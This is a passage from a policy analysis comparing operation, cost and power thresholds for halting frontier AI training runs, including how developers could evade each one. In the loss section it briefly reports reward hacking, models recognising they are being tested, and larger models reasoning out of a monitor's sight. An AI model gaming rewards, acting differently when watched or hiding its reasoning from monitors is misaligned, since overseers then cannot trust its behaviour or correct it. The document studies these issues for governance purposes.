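No one has trained a model this way at close to 10 gigawatts. But Google has trained Gemini models across data centers in different metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Sevilla and Troynikov also assumed that the training run was all pre-training, which is harder to divide between sites than reinforcement learning or producing synthetic data. Those two take up a growing share of the computing.

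These sites are far above the limits in the state bills, but the same assumptions can be applied to smaller sites. Ten sites of just under 20 megawatts could together perform about 10^27 operations in 100 days, ten times the threshold for a frontier model in California and New York. The model would be about a seventh of the size and each update would take longer, so a network of 0.3 petabits per second would be enough. A 1,000-kilometer ring would cost around $55 million, nearly all of it for digging. That is 3% of the cost of building the sites, or about 1% once the servers are included. A limit of 20 megawatts per site therefore affects how a company arranges its chips more than how many it can use for one model.

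Without a limit, Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to prefer single campuses until they need far more power than one place can supply. Each extra link between sites can fail, the software becomes more complicated, and a cable between states needs many permits. But smaller sites may get power sooner. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months, and utilities may prefer smaller customers in several regions to a giant one that might go bankrupt. Earlier access to power would offset some of the drawbacks of splitting up a campus to avoid a limit. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) also expects that the limited output of single power plants won't deter AI companies, because they can link data centers with fiber.

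Splitting a run gets harder as the number of sites grows. A 10-gigawatt run would need 500 sites of 20 megawatts each, and Sevilla and Troynikov think a network of more than a thousand sites would require different methods. They see little benefit in sites that small, "except perhaps for concealing them". A very low limit is therefore harder to get around than one of 20 or 50 megawatts.

The obvious remedy is to add together the power of all the sites that train one model. Legislators could use the capacity of the cables between sites as evidence that they train together, but IFP notes that large cloud companies already run private networks across whole continents. A test based on cables alone might therefore treat all of a cloud company's data centers as one site, including those that only store files. Counting only sites that exchange gradients would exclude the storage sites, but an inspector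 would have to find out what the cables carry.

### What counts as a site's power

Other gaps come from the definition of the megawatts. Closing them usually brings in some sites that the rule was not meant for.

A limit can apply to the power a site is built to use or the power it actually draws. AI servers average about 70% of their rated power, according to a figure EPRI cites, so a site that averages 20 megawatts may be able to draw nearly 29. A limit on actual use would allow such a site as long as the owner promised to keep its draw under the limit. A limit on rated capacity, like New York's, would not allow it, and can be applied before the site opens. But a rated-capacity limit also covers a bank's data center that has duplicate equipment and never draws half of its rated power.

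A limit on facility power allows more chips when cooling is more efficient. Under a 20-megawatt facility limit, an operator with a PUE (total facility power divided by IT power) of 1.4 has 14.3 megawatts for computers, while one with a PUE of 1.1 has 18.2. A limit on IT power would treat both alike and would not loosen as cooling improved, but inspectors would need meters inside the building. If legislators set the IT limit at 14.3 megawatts to match the first operator, it would also cover some well-cooled cloud sites whose total power is below 20 megawatts. The global average PUE is around 1.6, according to the Uptime Institute, so a facility limit is stricter for an old corporate data center than for a new AI site with the same computing load.

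A limit on demand at the grid connection would miss on-site generation, like the gas turbines that xAI used to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Adding generator capacity to grid capacity would include that generation but count some power twice. An ordinary cloud site with a 12-megawatt connection and 12 megawatts of backup diesel generators would appear to use 24 megawatts. A better rule would count the most power that the site's equipment can draw, whatever the source.

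Large AI sites normally open in phases. OpenAI planned to start its Abilene site with 200 megawatts and expand it to 1,200. If a law applies a 20-megawatt limit to each new phase separately, a company can stay under it by adding 19 megawatts at a time. New York's unsigned moratorium act treats an expansion of 20 megawatts or more as major, but it also adds together commonly owned facilities at the same site, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Adding up all phases, past and planned, would be safest. This would cover a cloud site that adds 2 megawatts to an existing 19, and a project whose later phases have not been built.

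A developer can rent space in shared buildings from several landlords and stay below the limit in each. The law could add up all the power one customer uses, whoever owns the buildings, but a retailer that rents ordinary servers in a dozen places might then exceed the limit. Adding up the power used by all the tenants in a building has a similar problem, because the total could exceed the limit even if no tenant is training AI.

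A test for dense racks, like the one in the federal moratorium bill, removes many of these false positives. Traditional data centers draw 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack and those built for AI draw 30 to 120, according to interface, so the bill's 20-kilowatt line falls between them. The test would still cover a site that only runs finished models.

Without a definition of a data center, a power limit would also cover heavy industry. Sevilla and Troynikov mention an aluminum smelter in Bahrain that uses 1.6 gigawatts, more than any AI data center in operation. New York's order avoids this by defining data centers and exempting uses such as manufacturing and research. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, the research exemption extends to quantum computing and biomedical work. The same exemption in a rule about dangerous AI could exempt a company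 that trains models to design viruses. An exemption based on the equipment, such as low-density racks, would be harder to abuse than one based on the owner's stated purpose.

A developer can also train in another country. IFP reported in 2024 that American companies were already looking abroad for electricity, and OpenAI later announced a one-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates. A law could extend the limit to every site that a domestic company owns or rents, but it would not apply to foreign competitors. The export ban in the federal bill covers almost anything containing a chip if the buyer would use it in an AI data center or for large-scale AI, so an exporter would have to know how each buyer intended to use the equipment. Dense cloud sites abroad would lose access to equipment even if they were not used for training.

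Smugglers also get chips past export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 660,000 would fill 46 sites of 20 megawatts.

### The cost of avoidance

The next table compares the three measures under these assumptions: the power limit applies to each site, the dollar limit is based on market prices for computing, and an operation counts the same at any precision.

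| What the developer does | Helps against a megawatt limit | Helps against a dollar line | Helps against an operation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains for longer on fewer chips | Yes | No | No |
| Splits the run between sites | Yes | No | No |
| Uses more efficient chips | Yes | Yes, if they are also cheaper per operation | No |
| Moves to 8-bit arithmetic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses better algorithms or distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
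| Relabels training as experiments | No | Yes, if only the final run counts | Yes, if only the final run counts |

A developer has more ways to avoid a megawatt limit than a cost limit or an operation limit, and can still train the same model. Splitting the run might add 1% to the cost of a project and 5% to the training time. Training for twice as long at lower power uses little extra electricity and few extra chip-hours, though the model is finished later. To stay below an operation limit honestly, a developer has to reduce the operations needed, for example by distilling a better model, or accept a weaker model.

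A power limit is harder for a developer to evade by relabeling its work than a loosely defined dollar limit. Electricity use doesn't depend on whether the owner calls the work training, research or customer service, so relabeling doesn't help unless the law exempts some of those uses.

Avoiding a power limit also takes physical preparation. A company with one large campus cannot turn it into ten small ones in the first months of a halt, but Google or Microsoft could spread a training run across data centers they already own. A cap on the power each existing site may draw would therefore restrict single-campus developers more than the biggest cloud companies, unless the law added up the power used at all of a company's sites from the start.

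## Do cost and power still track what a model can do?

Operations, dollars and megawatts all measure what goes into training a model, but the harm it could do depends on its abilities. Cost and power track those abilities less directly than operations do, because more money or electricity improves a model mainly by allowing more operations. A limit on either therefore has all the faults of an operation count, plus uncertainty about chips, prices and utilization.

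A broad definition of cost is a partial exception because it includes human-written data and researchers' pay, which can improve a model without adding any operations. But the cost tests in SB 1047 and New York's 2025 bill counted only the cost of computing.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably fewer. Kaplan attributes this to very fast improvement in algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

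The figure includes post-training, a clarification that *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) attributes to a post by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder. The models therefore fall below the threshold even under California's law, which counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

But Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, says they may have used more than 10^26 operations, and guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. This is an outsider's inference, but if it is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's best models while missing others that were ahead of most competitors.

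The next table shows how large a training run each kind of limit would allow. It uses SemiAnalysis's early 2026 composite prices and assumes 40% utilization and a 20-megawatt site that trains one model for 90 days.

| Limit | H100, 16-bit | B200, 16-bit | B200, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $100 million | 5.1 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
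| 20 MW for 90 days | 4.4 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

A $100 million threshold on its own would cover some training runs just below 10^26 operations. It would miss a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $59 million on H100s or $34 million on B200s. SB 1047's combined test of cost and operations would have covered no model below 10^26 operations, whatever its cost.

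A 20-megawatt limit applies to a site rather than to the model trained there. The Indiana campus that Anthropic shares with Amazon is about 50 times that size, so a limit on operating sites would cover it whether Anthropic trained its best model there or a minor one. But a competitor with equally good algorithms could train the model of 3 × 10^25 operations at a site just under 20 megawatts, in about 60 days on H100s or 40 on B200s.

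Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, 机器之心 reports. The equivalent cost threshold would be $11 million to $20 million at the prices in the table. That would cover many more companies, including some of the startups that Wiener's $100 million figure was meant to reassure.

### How fast a line would have to fall

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth as many operations to reach the same capability as a year earlier. Epoch AI assumed a threefold yearly gain when it calculated the best length for a training run.

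To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would have to lower the line each year:

line after t years = line today ÷ (algorithmic gain × hardware gain)^t

The hardware gain is 1 for an operation count because better chips do not change what an operation can achieve. For the other limits, the table uses Epoch AI's rates of 1.45 for dollars and 1.4 for megawatts.

| Line today | Algorithmic gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
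|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 operations | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| $100 million | 3 | $23 million | $5.3 million | $1.2 million |
| $100 million | 6 | $11 million | $1.3 million | $150,000 |
| 20 MW | 3 | 4.8 MW | 1.1 MW | 270 kW |
| 20 MW | 6 | 2.4 MW | 280 kW | 34 kW |

At the sixfold yearly rate, better algorithms alone would loosen any of these limits 216-fold in three years, while cheaper computing would loosen the dollar limit only about threefold. The choice of unit therefore matters much less than whether anyone lowers the limit. If the limits were lowered to keep pace with algorithms, by the third year a university department could afford to reach the dollar limit, and the power limit would be about the draw of three H100 servers. A legislature seems very unlikely to adopt either.

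The sixfold rate may not apply to small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token, improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, gains measured at the frontier overstate the gains available to someone with a few servers, and a threshold that fell sixfold a year would eventually be too strict.

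But progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then. Larger training runs also reduce this error, so the figures don't measure algorithmic efficiency directly, but they suggest that writing a fixed yearly rate into law would be risky.

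### Gains that the count misses

In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter described three problems with algorithmic progress that regulators could not solve by updating one number. An update would be enough if algorithmic progress reduced the operations needed for every model by the same factor.

Some operations improve a model far more than others. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, probably starting from the older GPT-4o. This additional training likely took less than 10% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI thinks that using the same computing for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

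DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows a similar effect. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much computing as pre-training its base model. These comparisons somewhat overstate the gains from training, because reasoning models also use more computing on each answer. Reinforcement learning also works this well only on a strong base model, which still takes a lot of pre-training.

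Such gains from so little computing should also become rarer. Epoch AI found that the computing used for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would grow from a tenth of the pre-training total to match it within half a year, and a count that included post-training would then reflect the increase.

A cost limit handles reinforcement learning slightly better than an operation count does, if the law bases cost on the GPU-hours a developer actually used. Reinforcement learning tends to use chips inefficiently. At half the usual utilization, 10% more operations would add 20% to the bill, which is still a small increase for a jump from 50% to 95%.

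The second problem is that developers also use computing outside the training run. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and producing synthetic data took computing equal to about 25% of its pre-training budget. Developers also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A power limit at the site covers this work automatically, but a dollar limit would cover it only if the definition of cost included it.

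Third, a model can become more capable after training ends. OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests when it could use tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code improves Claude's programming by connecting it to other software. No measure of training can capture these gains. A limit on power would at least restrict how many copies of a model a company could run at once.

Epoch AI suggests keeping operation counts and combining them with tests of the models and rules for companies or particular applications. It expects new abilities to keep appearing first in the models that use the most computing.

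### Hooker's criticism and the case for a filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made a more fundamental criticism in her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes the evidence for policymakers. Doctors can use a threshold for low birth weight because good evidence connects weight to harm. A threshold on computing operations relies on two weaker connections, from computing to a model's ability and from ability to risk.

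Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model without more training computation. Risk also depends on what the data contained, who uses the model and what safety work the developer has done. So a threshold could burden harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. It could also draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Cohere also warns that developers might focus on staying below the threshold instead of making their models safer.

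One of its examples is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but scored worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. The two models are closer in operations than in parameters, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon therefore used about five times as many operations, though it has more than twenty times as many parameters. Llama also came out seven months later. The example is good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that operation counts fail to rank models released at the same time.

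Erben and colleagues, outside experts for the European Commission, accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. They still consider training compute the best available proxy before a model is released, as long as regulators use it only to choose the 10 to 20 leading models for closer examination.

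Results since then have weakened this defense too, because training compute is now a less reliable guide to capability even among models released around the same time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest training run at the time. It scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, released two months later, scored 149, although it probably had a smaller base model. And if Kaplan is right about the Claude models, some developers reach the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, while others may use far more and still be behind it.

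For a reporting rule, this is tolerable. A regulator who sets the threshold low enough will catch most of the leading models and some that turn out to be unimportant. The European Commission can also correct a miss by designating a model that falls below its threshold.

### Why a halt needs a wider margin

If the threshold for a halt misses a dangerous model, regulators have no chance to correct the mistake. A developer who trains such a model just below the threshold has already done what the halt was meant to prevent, and may be able to copy or release the model before anyone notices.

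The correlation between computing and capability would also be less useful under a halt. It comes from when developers could train at any size they could afford. If a law capped every run at 10^26 operations, the serious competitors would probably all train close to the cap. Differences between their models would then come from algorithms, data and reinforcement learning, none of which the cap measures.

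Setting the limit well below the level that seems dangerous would help for a while. Suppose regulators think that a model trained with 10^26 operations would be dangerous and stop all runs above 10^25. The tenfold margin would last 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or 1.3 years if it grew sixfold. After that, a developer could legally train a model as capable as the one the regulators were worried about.

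Progress might slow during a halt, since researchers need computing to test new algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a limit on the size of each training run would free up chips for experiments and could even speed up work on algorithms. A limit on a site's power would restrict experiments as well as training runs, which is an advantage over limits on operations or on the cost of a final run.

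These numbers matter most for an international pause that relies on monitoring large clusters. The commenter backslashN mentions Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than Plan A's planners thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that such a pause could not last as long.

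Nesov replies that the result depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and algorithms have since become three times as efficient, an equivalent model still needs 10^26 operations. That means running about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which would be difficult to hide. But if algorithms became another six times as efficient, the same model would need only about 5,000 chips.

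A halt has to rely on inputs, because there is no finished model to test. The limit can be set in operations, money or power, but it must either be far enough below the dangerous level to allow for several years of better algorithms or be lowered on a schedule. Either approach would stop many harmless projects.

### Limiting pre-training loss instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using a measure of the model itself, pre-training loss, which is the model's error in predicting text it has not seen before. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives this loss for OpenAI's models. Under his proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not go past each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

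*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. If loss kept falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

Loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computing, so it avoids the main fault shared by operations, dollars and megawatts. A rule based on loss would treat two base models with the same loss alike, even if one took ten times as many operations to train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the AI evaluator METR who calls loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

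Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it misses everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 a loss of 0.902, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart.

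Loss has fallen much faster in 2026, but capability scores have not accelerated to the same degree. This reverses the earlier pattern, when capability scores accelerated while loss fell slowly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change the last phase of pre-training or use a different training objective, then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but a company that wanted a worse capability score would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test.

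Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how loss can misrepresent capability. A model that could never produce the letter Z might be very capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but it might be unclear whether a more ordinary change counted as cheating. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token look lower than OpenAI's. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve this with a shared test set.

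Third, Kaplan argues that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which could be more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests, the average score for misaligned behavior was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, its largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable was also the most likely to recognize that it was in a test. Larger base models carry a different risk, because they can reason more without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

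Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss because it would buy time. They expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms without using them in large runs, so progress could jump once the limit ended or someone broke it. They would therefore also restrict research on pre-training algorithms. The same jump could follow a halt based on operations, money or power.

A regulator that switched to loss would be able to observe much less. Developers can forecast loss from smaller runs, but an outsider can confirm it only with access to the model and a test set that the developer hasn't trained on. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add tests of trained models, with independent evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to such evaluators. This could work for companies that cooperate, but an inspector looking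 for a hidden training run would have no model to test and would still have to look for chips and electricity.

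## How could the measures be combined in a trigger for a halt?

A law that halts training could combine limits on operations, cost and power in several ways, and the same limits can produce very different results depending on the design. The law could stop a run only if it exceeds every limit, or stop any run that exceeds at least one. It could also use one measure to choose which projects inspectors examine and another to decide which ones must stop.

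### All, any or two stages

Suppose the limits are 10^26 operations, $100 million of computing at market prices, and 20 megawatts at any one site. The table lists seven hypothetical training runs, each lasting 90 days, with costs based on early 2026 rental prices. The last column shows which models we assume would be dangerous. A real regulator would not know this in advance.

| Run | Operations | Computing cost | Power at largest site | Dangerous? |
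|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship: a leading company's next model | 3 × 10^26 | $170 million | 43 MW | Yes |
| Low-cost: a smaller rival, using 8-bit arithmetic | 1.5 × 10^26 | $85 million | 21 MW | Yes |
| Split: one model trained across four sites | 2 × 10^26 | $227 million | 14 MW | Yes |
| Efficient: a small run with excellent algorithms | 3 × 10^25 | $34 million | 9 MW | Yes |
| Video: a large video generator | 2 × 10^26 | $392 million | 90 MW | No |
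| Wasteful: a weak model on badly used chips | 6 × 10^25 | $235 million | 54 MW | No |
| Tenant: a small model on a big shared campus | 2 × 10^24 | $4 million | 100 MW | No |

In the two-stage design, a developer with a training budget above $10 million has to submit its plans. Inspectors then stop the run if the planned training would use more than 10^26 operations.

| Run | All limits exceeded | Any limit exceeded | Two stages |
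|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Low-cost | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Split | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Efficient | Missed | Missed | Examined, then missed |
| Video | Stopped needlessly | Stopped needlessly | Stopped needlessly |
| Wasteful | Allowed | Stopped needlessly | Examined, then allowed |
| Tenant | Allowed | Stopped needlessly | Allowed |

If a run has to exceed all the limits to trigger a halt, a developer can avoid the halt by staying under any one of them. The low-cost run is missed because its computing is cheap, and the split run is missed because no single site is large. After its June 2024 amendment, California's SB 1047 required a model to exceed limits on both operations and cost, which made sense for a bill meant to reassure startups. A halt is meant to prevent dangerous runs, and requiring a run to exceed every limit would stop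 only one of the four runs considered here.

An "or" rule prevents these escapes because the developer has to stay under every limit. Casper and colleagues favor this approach for cost and operations. But the rule also stops every run that any one of the three measures would stop by mistake. It stops the wasteful run because the developer paid a lot for little computing, and the tenant's run because other companies on the campus use a lot of electricity. If GPU rents rose, the cost limit would stop more runs that use little computing.

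The two-stage rule does best in this example, though it stops exactly the runs that a plain limit of 10^26 operations would stop. The inquiry also lets inspectors see the plans, including those for the efficient run, before the chips start running. Inspectors could stop the efficient run by lowering the decisive limit to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, but that would also stop the wasteful run.

They could also judge each plan by what the model will probably be able to do. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal that developers predict a model's test results from early evaluations, and that regulators impose extra requirements on those who predict badly. A good forecast could let them stop the efficient run and allow the video generator. But forecasts of dangerous abilities are still unreliable, and a developer that wants permission to train has a reason to predict that its model will be harmless.

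The measure used to open the inquiry also determines which plans regulators see. If they examined only sites above 20 megawatts, they would miss the plans for the split run and the efficient one. A budget threshold of $10 million would cover both, but that amount buys only about 9 × 10^24 operations on B200 chips, which means many other developers would also have to submit plans. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations because the lower figure would cover too many models for officials to evaluate. They projected that between 25 and about 2,000 models would exceed 10^25 operations, with projection dates running up to August 2026. Reviewing a plan takes less work than testing a finished model, but a regulator with a small staff could still fall behind.

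### When each measure gives notice

The three measures become known at different times. A developer arranges power first, when it plans a data center and applies for a grid connection. It then budgets for chips or a cloud contract. A reliable operation count comes last, once the developer has chosen the model's design and the amount of data.

Erben and colleagues divide a model's development into six stages according to what the developer knows about its computing. The last column of the table adds what a regulator could learn about the three measures.

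| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows | Information for a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Most computing available, approximate model size | Site power, rough budget |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Rough number of parameters, amount of data | Rough cost and operations |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A design tested in smaller runs | Better estimates of both |
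| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final design, chips reserved for the run | Reliable cost and operations |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual speed of the chips | Actual power draw |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months later | Total computing used | Final cost and operations |

An "and" rule can't take effect until the regulator knows all three figures, while an "or" rule can take effect as soon as any one of them exceeds its limit. Under a two-stage rule, the regulator can open an inquiry based on early, rough information and wait for better information before ordering a halt.

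Data-center power gives the longest warning of a training run, but only for the first run at each site. Once the data center is open, its owner can train more models there without requesting more power from the utility. Tracking budgets can also miss new runs at companies that own their chips, because they needn't buy anything to assign existing machines to a new model. For later runs at the same site, the first firm evidence may be the company's internal decision to reserve the chips.

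Erben and colleagues recommend requiring notice at that point, when the developer has good estimates but hasn't yet used most of the computing. Their table puts it no more than two weeks before training, but their summary suggests that companies typically settle the allocation three to four weeks before, so a regulator could have nearly a month's notice or only a few days'.

A few days' notice is enough for a reporting duty, since officials mainly want to know that a model is coming. Even late notice does little harm if they can test the model once it exists. A halt requires more notice because officials have to check the developer's figures, hear any objections and issue an order, and a court may have to review the order. Once training begins, each day of delay adds to the computing that the halt was meant to prevent.

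Under the AI Act's reporting rule, notice could come too late for a halt. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will cross the threshold. Suppose the developer of the flagship model learns this when it reserves its chips, four days before training, and takes the full two weeks. The notice arrives on the tenth day of training, when the run has used 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than the efficient run uses in total. The unfinished model would probably be weaker than a finished one of that size, but the developer could keep it and continue training it later.

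Regulators who need a month or more would have to act on estimates from the design stage, when the number of operations is still uncertain. If the true figure could be twice the estimate, they would have to question every plan estimated at more than 5 × 10^25 operations to be sure of stopping runs above 10^26. Developers would also struggle to show that a planned model is harmless, though Erben and colleagues suggest that they could compare its design and functions with those of existing models.

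Legislators could shift this problem to developers by requiring approval before any run above the limit. A developer that filed late would have to wait, so it would have a reason to disclose its plans early. But a slow regulator would hold up harmless runs too.

This assumes that a training run has a clear beginning. Some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and the operations accumulate over months. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when a developer commits to a training program that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. Large-scale reinforcement learning on an existing model leaves less time before the run, because the developer can skip the design stage and may need fewer experiments.

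### Moving the test to the company

A company's total spending is easier to know in advance than the size of its next model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes basing AI regulation on the developer instead of the model. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a law could count spending on computing alone.

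They also describe mixed versions. A law could regulate every activity of a company that has trained one model with 10^26 operations, or one that cost $100 million in computing. It could also cover only companies that have trained a 10^26-operation model and whose annual spending reaches a certain level. California and New York similarly now combine an operation count with revenue to decide which companies have the fullest duties.

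One argument for this approach is that training computation has become hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the operations in a failed run should count, and whether a model that keeps learning from its users is still in training. They also imagine a covered model that discovers a much better design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. The law would have to specify whether the new model is also covered because an older one helped to design it. A test of total research spending avoids most of these questions.

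Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government train powerful systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each far below the threshold. Or it might have a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which the law often regulates as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in one part can spread to the rest.

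Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025), who advised California after the SB 1047 veto, were less enthusiastic about company-level tests. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, they distinguish thresholds based on the developer, such as its size, from thresholds based on what went into a model, such as computing or money. They doubted that general measures of company size suit the AI industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test partly addresses this doubt because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI, so it would exclude a retailer with huge sales and a small AI laboratory.

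A company could try to split its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields, for example by treating banks under common control as one entity. They expect such schemes to be obvious in AI because so few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier.

They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a threshold for models, which now looks doubtful. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2026 rate, it spends $1 billion about every nine days. The list of leading companies has changed much more slowly than their budgets, so naming the companies might work better than setting a dollar figure.

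Including planned spending helps when a company grows as fast as DeepSeek, which spent far less than $1 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 but well over $1 billion in the first seven months of 2026. If most of this went to research, a test based only on the previous year's spending would not cover DeepSeek until January 2027. A test that included planned spending could cover it in 2026, if someone could establish what it planned to spend.

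The most serious objection is that a rich company may be doing nothing dangerous while a small one is. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, have disclosed research computing budgets far below the $1 billion threshold. If either discovered how to train a dangerous model cheaply, the test would miss that company but still cover one that spent $2 billion on a mediocre chatbot. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to companies behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to that problem. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and think the largest developers would need special rules in any case.

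Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss duties ranging from disclosure to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants receive, but they don't propose a halt. Those duties suit a company-level test because they apply to an organization's conduct in general. If the same test triggered a halt, legislators would still have to specify what the company must stop. Stopping all its AI work would cut off its customers and end its safety research, while stopping only large training runs would again require regulators to measure each run.

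### Publishing how a company uses its computing

Another possibility is to limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making more capable models. This requires measuring how the company uses all its chips. Anthropic published a first attempt on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing.

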